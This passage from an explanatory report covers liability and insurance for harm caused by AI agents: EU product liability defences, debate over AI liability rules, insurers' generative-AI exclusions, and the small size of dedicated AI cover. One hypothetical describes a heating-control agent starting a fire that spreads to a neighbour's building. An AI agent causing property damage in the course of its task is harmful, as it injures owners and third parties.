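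Even consumers might lose their claims. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and one bad decision in a million may not make it defective. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. In these cases the victim bears the loss, which is close to Matthias's responsibility gap. Countries can choose to close the gap by denying manufacturers this defence. Finland will continue to do so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

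The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said the AI Act was enough. The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems, so it does not by itself settle who should compensate a business like the shipping company.

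### What insurers exclude

In January 2026, American insurers gained standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, which cover other people's claims for injury and property damage. Verisk, which writes standard insurance forms, defined generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", according to the Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The definition resembles the system test. It would include an agent built on a language model, but not software that only follows written rules, such as CrowdStrike's faulty file.

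National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes an insurance form that excludes injury and damage "arising from" generative AI. Suppose an agent that controls a warehouse's heating starts a fire, and the fire spreads to a neighbour's building because the owner had neglected the sprinklers. The insurer could argue that the whole claim arose from AI and refuse to pay any of it. The owner would reply that most of the damage came from the neglected sprinklers. If the court agreed with the insurer, the owner would lose all cover even if the agent had contributed only 40% of the loss. The exclusion therefore gives the owner good reason to blame a person and the insurer good reason to blame the agent.

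Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that insurers were filing more AI exclusions with regulators, but that nobody would know how widely insurers used them until customers renewed their policies. Stewarts says that typical cyber policies still cover unauthorised access to a victim's systems, whether by a person or a machine, and that insurers have not widely adopted AI exclusions that would change this.

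Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors, but the amounts are small. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That would pay about 3% of the shipping company's loss. George Lewin-Smith, who heads the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest AI companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of liability cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.
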